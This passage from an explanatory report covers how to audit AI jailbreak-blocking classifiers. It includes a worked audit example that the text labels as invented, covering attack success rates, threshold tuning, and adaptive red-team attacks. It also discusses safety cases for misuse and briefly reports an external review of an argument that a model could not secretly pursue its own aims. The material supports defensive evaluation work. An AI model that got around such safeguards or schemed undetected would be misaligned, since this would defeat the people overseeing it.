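Some secrecy is necessary. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help someone build a weapon, and publishing test items makes them less useful for the next test. But secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell why a company is keeping something secret.

Testers can publish much about a result without helping attackers, including the product version, the effort spent, the success counts, who paid for the test and whether the company could block publication. FAR.AI published most of this but left out operational details, and it offers an unredacted version to governments, AI developers and established researchers who ask for it.

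An independent auditor can check a sample of the transcripts that a tester keeps private. If the tester holds 5,000 transcripts and the auditor finds no scoring mistakes in a random 100, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% are wrongly scored. The public learns that the scores are reliable without seeing an attack. The auditor should choose the sample, because the tester could pick easy cases.

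It is undecided who would appoint such auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Three major proposals in the US Congress would set up government evaluations of advanced models, though none had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another US proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government already does with large banks.

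Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest borrowing from computer security, where a coordination center has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. An equivalent for AI would grade each jailbreak by a common standard and tell every affected developer. Researchers could publish after a limited delay. A company could write similar terms into its contracts with testers now, giving itself 90 days to fix a flaw but no power to suppress the result. Testers might still go easy on a client whose business they hope to keep, so changing contractors from time to time would also help.

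## A worked audit from claim to decision

Suppose the developers of a new classifier report that it cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 2%. They tested 200 jailbreak prompts in one run and compared the classifier with an existing guard model set to its default threshold. This claim and all the audit results below are invented.

The buyer is a company whose chatbot has a million conversations a day and already uses the existing guard model (the old guard, for short). The company worries mainly about scams. It has built a feature that lets the chatbot send emails, but hasn't launched it because scammers would want to use it. The company could make one of four decisions about the new classifier:

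- Reject it.
- Use it for logging only. Staff read some of the conversations it flags, but it blocks nothing.
- Use it as one layer, blocking requests alongside the old guard.
- Rely on it to justify a release, which here means launching the email feature because the classifier is in place.

Before seeing any results, the company sets two limits. Its safeguards may block at most 0.3% of conversations, and it will launch the email feature only if attackers who adapt achieve fewer than 10% of their goals. AI companies don't always make commitments like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes OpenAI for listing possible safeguard tests without promising to run them, and for leaving the verdict to an internal group at the time.

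### Cheap checks first

The first check is to calculate a confidence interval for the announced 2% rate. Four successes in 200 attempts gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 5.0%, so the true rate could be twice that high.

Next, the company corrects the comparison, which takes an hour because it already runs the old guard. At its default threshold, the old guard flags far fewer harmless test questions than the new classifier, so the company lowers the threshold until both flag the same share. Now 12 of the 200 attacks succeed against the old guard instead of 40, or 6%, with an interval of about 3.5% to 10.2%. The tenfold gain shrinks to roughly threefold. If we treat the results as two separate samples, the gain could be anywhere from none to ninefold. The item-by-item results are more informative. Nine attacks succeeded only against the old guard, one only against the new classifier, and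 three against both, so the gap is probably between 1 and 7 percentage points. The new classifier still looks better, but not by enough to justify a launch without further tests.

People then re-score a sample of the answers. A blocked request produces no answer, so they read only the 50 answers that got past the new classifier and the 70 that got past the old guard. They find 7 real successes against the new classifier, where the automated judge had counted 4, and 14 against the old guard, where it had counted 12. The judge had missed some harmful answers that opened with a disclaimer. The gain is now twofold, and the company decides to have people score all later tests.

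To see whether the result repeats, the company runs the same prompts five more times. It gets 5 to 9 successes per run against the new classifier and 12 to 17 against the old guard, so random variation in the chatbot's answers doesn't explain the gap. The company doesn't test retrained copies of the classifier because it will use this copy.

The last quick check uses 200 attacks that another firm collected after the classifier's release. The company doesn't use its own abuse reports because they would contain too many attacks that the old guard had missed. Fourteen attacks succeed against the new classifier and 22 against the old guard, a gap of 4 points with an interval from about 0 to 8. The email launch now looks unlikely, because if 7% of attacks succeed when the attackers know nothing about the classifier, the rate will probably pass 10% once they adapt.

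### A week of traffic, then three weeks of attacks

The company now runs both tools in shadow mode for a week, which takes little work. At the thresholds used so far, the old guard flags 21,000 of 7 million conversations (0.3%) and the new classifier flags 63,000 (0.9%). Almost all of these are false alarms, because scams are rare. This difference had not shown up on the developers' harmless test questions.

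To stay within its limit, the company raises the new classifier's threshold until it also flags 0.3%. At that threshold, 21 of the 200 attacks from the new source succeed, compared with 22 against the old guard, so replacing the old guard would barely help. But each tool catches some attacks that the other misses. When the company raises both thresholds so that together they flag 0.3%, only 15 attacks get past the pair. The new classifier is therefore most useful as a second layer, although the drop from 22 successful attacks to 15 could be partly luck.

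Comparing the pair with the old guard alone also keeps the company from crediting the new classifier with another safeguard's effect. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, found that two setups distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. But the model provider's own blocking accounted for 55.3 points of that separation, while the two added controls contributed −4.3 and 0.0. Neither setup met the 20% limit the study had set on harmless requests blocked, because the upper confidence bounds were 51.8% and 40.9%.

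Finally, the company pays a contractor to attack the product for three weeks. The attackers have 50 goals and up to 200 tries at each, and they see a message whenever a safeguard blocks them. They achieve 44 goals against the old guard alone and 31 against the old guard and new classifier together. That 62% success rate against the pair, with an interval of about 48% to 74%, is too high for the company to rely on these safeguards to launch the email feature. But the pair stops 13 more goals than the old guard alone, so the company adds the new classifier as a layer and keeps the email feature on hold.

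### When to stop

The company ran the checks roughly from least to most expensive, so that a bad early result could make the later ones unnecessary. It should stop as soon as no remaining check could change its decision. If the retuned old guard had matched the new classifier on the developers' own prompts, which were the most likely to favor the new classifier, the company could reasonably have rejected it within the first hour. If the pair had done no better than the old guard during the shadow week, logging would have been the only use left, and the company could have skipped the adaptive test. If the developers won't let a buyer run the tool, the audit should end there.

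A company that mainly needs to decide whether to release a product should have a skilled tester spend one afternoon attacking it before anyone collects new data. If the tester succeeds repeatedly, no result on fixed prompts can justify the release. If the tester fails, the company has learned little and still needs the full test.

### How much evidence each decision needs

| Decision | What happens if it is wrong | Evidence needed |
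|---|---|---|
| Reject | The company loses whatever protection the tool would have added | No gain over a retuned baseline, or too many false alarms at any useful threshold |
| Log only | Staff waste time and read private conversations for no reason | Enough real cases among the flags to be worth reading |
| One layer | Harmless users lose answers, and attackers succeed about as often as before | Fewer successful attacks than with the existing safeguards, at the same overall false alarm rate |
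| Rely on it | The harm that the company was holding back the release to prevent | Adaptive tests of the whole product that meet a limit set in advance, outside review, and a plan for when the safeguards fail |

The company needs to know how much harm the second layer prevents to decide whether to buy it, and how much harm remains to decide whether to release the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 scammers a year try to use the chatbot and succeed as often as the attacks from the new source did. The second layer would cut the number of successful scams from 110 to 75. If each scam costs its victims $2,000, the layer prevents $70,000 of losses a year and is worth buying if it costs less than that. If the harm were a biological weapon, preventing 35 successes couldn't justify a release that still allowed 75.

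The evidence therefore has to be stronger when a failure would do more harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares advanced AI with car electronics and aircraft software, where official standards set how much safety work each level of risk requires. No such standard exists for advanced AI, so developers decide for themselves. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends that requirements rise as models become more useful for biological weapons, even within the same risk category. It also recommends judging each way of offering a model separately. The invented company should do the same, because safeguards that are good enough for its chatbot aren't good enough for its email feature.

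### From test results to a release decision

In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published the five-step guidance described in the first section, along with a template of questions for developers. The first step turns a usage policy into a requirement that testers can check. The company's ban on scams might become "the safeguards must prevent people without hacking skills from sending scams through the email feature."

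The second step is a list of safeguards in three groups. System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behavior out of it. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as a program for fixing new jailbreaks, keep the others working. The new classifier would be one system safeguard, so even a perfect test result would leave most of the plan unexamined.

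For the remaining steps, the institute recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's. It also suggests sharing the final justification with outside reviewers and publishing a redacted version. The institute can't always act as the outsider itself. Kelly (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute would not get access to test the two companies' new models.

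The guidance tells developers to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but the AI Security Institute later acknowledged that developers still needed to know what to measure and where to set the limit. It addressed this with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows the British defense ministry in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For misuse, the paper describes inability cases, which argue that the model can't do the harmful task, and control cases, which argue that safeguards stop people from using the model's ability to do it.

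*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* works through a control case for novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Testers record how long they need to get each harmful request answered. A separate test measures how long it takes to get around account bans, and the developer adds that time to the total. The developer then estimates how the delay changes a novice's chance of causing harm, using the equation

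p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of harmful requests answered, Q is the number a novice completes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. p_pre and p_post give the chance of success after a given time without and with safeguards, respectively. With safeguards, a novice takes longer to reach the same chance of success, and some novices will have given up by then.

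Suppose 100 novices a year start a project that needs 50 answers from a model, and that anyone who gets all 50 has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 50 days at one a day. If 20 novices would persist that long, the expected number of successes is 2 a year. Safeguards that add a day per answer stretch the project to 100 days. If only 4 novices would persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.4. If 0.1 successes a year would be expected without the model, then the model adds 1.9 a year without safeguards and 0.3 with them. A developer whose limit is 0.5 added successes a year could release the model with safeguards.

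The announced fall from 20% to 2% can't go into this calculation, because it doesn't measure how long an attacker needs. The company's adaptive test would be usable if the contractor had recorded the hours spent on each goal.

### Where the argument is weakest

The estimate of how many people would persist is the weakest part of the example. If 8 novices rather than 4 would continue for 100 days, the model adds 0.7 successes a year and exceeds the limit. Attacking the safeguards for longer wouldn't show which number is right. The paper calls its calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and supports many of its claims only with "expert assessment." An uncertain model can still show which guess the decision depends on.

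A universal jailbreak would also seriously weaken the argument. If novices could find or buy one in 10 days and then use it for all 50 requests, the project would take 60 days. If 16 novices would persist that long, the model would add 1.5 successes a year. The paper relies on the one-month response time described earlier, which is fast enough in its simulation because risk takes three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appears. That works for projects that take months but, as the paper acknowledges, not for harms that need only a few answers. A scam email needs only one, so the invented company couldn't use this argument for its email feature.

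Small doubts about individual claims also add up. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case for cyber misuse that had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. The outline of the misuse case has eleven claims at its lowest level. If a reviewer were 95% sure of each and the doubts were independent, the chance that all eleven hold would be only 57%. That figure is somewhat pessimistic as a measure of the whole case, because one false claim may not push the risk over the limit if the other estimates are cautious. Even so, a strong classifier test isn't enough to support the case if its other claims are guesses.

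Other critics object more broadly to how AI developers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they pass a final test. They warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety," a document that only confirms a decision already made. The invented company has a similar problem because it built a risky feature and then looked for a classifier to make it safe. It could instead limit the feature to people who have already written to the user, which would prevent most mass scams even if both classifiers failed.

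Listing known doubts doesn't guarantee rigor either. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that confidence figures can be manipulated to look rigorous, and recommends recording why developers dismiss any doubt so that reviewers can check the reason.

Outside review can find problems that the developer missed. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacked expert-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak evidence that this would hold in real use. They also challenged an assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm,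 citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. The review covered a model's abilities rather than its safeguards, but generalizing from test tasks to real use is just as uncertain for a classifier.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* examined protections against biological misuse. It judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence of robustness, though not a complete safety case, and that Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards.

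### What to ask the developers for

A buyer can send this list before running any tests. If developers can't share an item for security reasons, they should say that it exists, explain what it supports, and let a trusted reviewer see it.

- The exact claim, the attackers it covers, and the use it is meant to support.
- A copy of the tool or an account for testing it, with the version and threshold used in the reported test.
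- The result for every test item, for the tool and for each baseline.
- The version and threshold of each baseline, and the number of settings tried for each method.
- The sources of the training data, and a list of every benchmark the developers ran, including those they didn't report.
- The number of training runs and test runs, with the result of each.
- The judge's instructions and error rates, and a sample of answers to re-score.
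- For each adaptive test, the attackers' access, hours, number of tries, stopping rule and successes.
- The false alarm rate on real traffic at the same threshold as the headline result, broken down by language and user group.
- Results for a complete product with and without the tool, including what happens after a flag.
- The number of outside tests the developers commissioned, who paid for them, and whether the testers could publish freely.
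- Known failures, and any doubts the developers dismissed, with their reasons.
- How outsiders can report a jailbreak, and how soon the developers tell customers about one.
- The date after which the developers would no longer rely on these results.

### When to audit again

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which tests the rules that govern groups of AI agents, recommends certifying a system again after any change to its model, instructions, rules or resources. It advises repeating the procedure in each new setting instead of carrying over old figures. For a classifier, these events should trigger a new audit:

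- The developer changes the classifier, its threshold, the model it guards or the fallback model.
- The product gains a tool or permission, such as sending email.
- The guarded model becomes more capable in a dangerous field.
- Someone reports a jailbreak of this tool or a similar one. UK AISI also counts new software for building agents, because it can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed.
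- The share of conversations flagged changes suddenly, for example from 0.3% to 0.5% in a week.
- The product reaches a new country, language or group of users.
- Someone uses the product to cause serious harm.
- The expiry date of the evidence passes.

The company can start with the checks that the event affects. If it adds a language, it needs to test new attacks and run a week of shadow traffic in that language. If it changes the threshold, it needs to recount both misses and false alarms. Jailbreak reports are the least dependable trigger, because they may never reach the buyer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from keeping records of their models' risks. A buyer should therefore set a date for the next audit even if nobody reports a problem.
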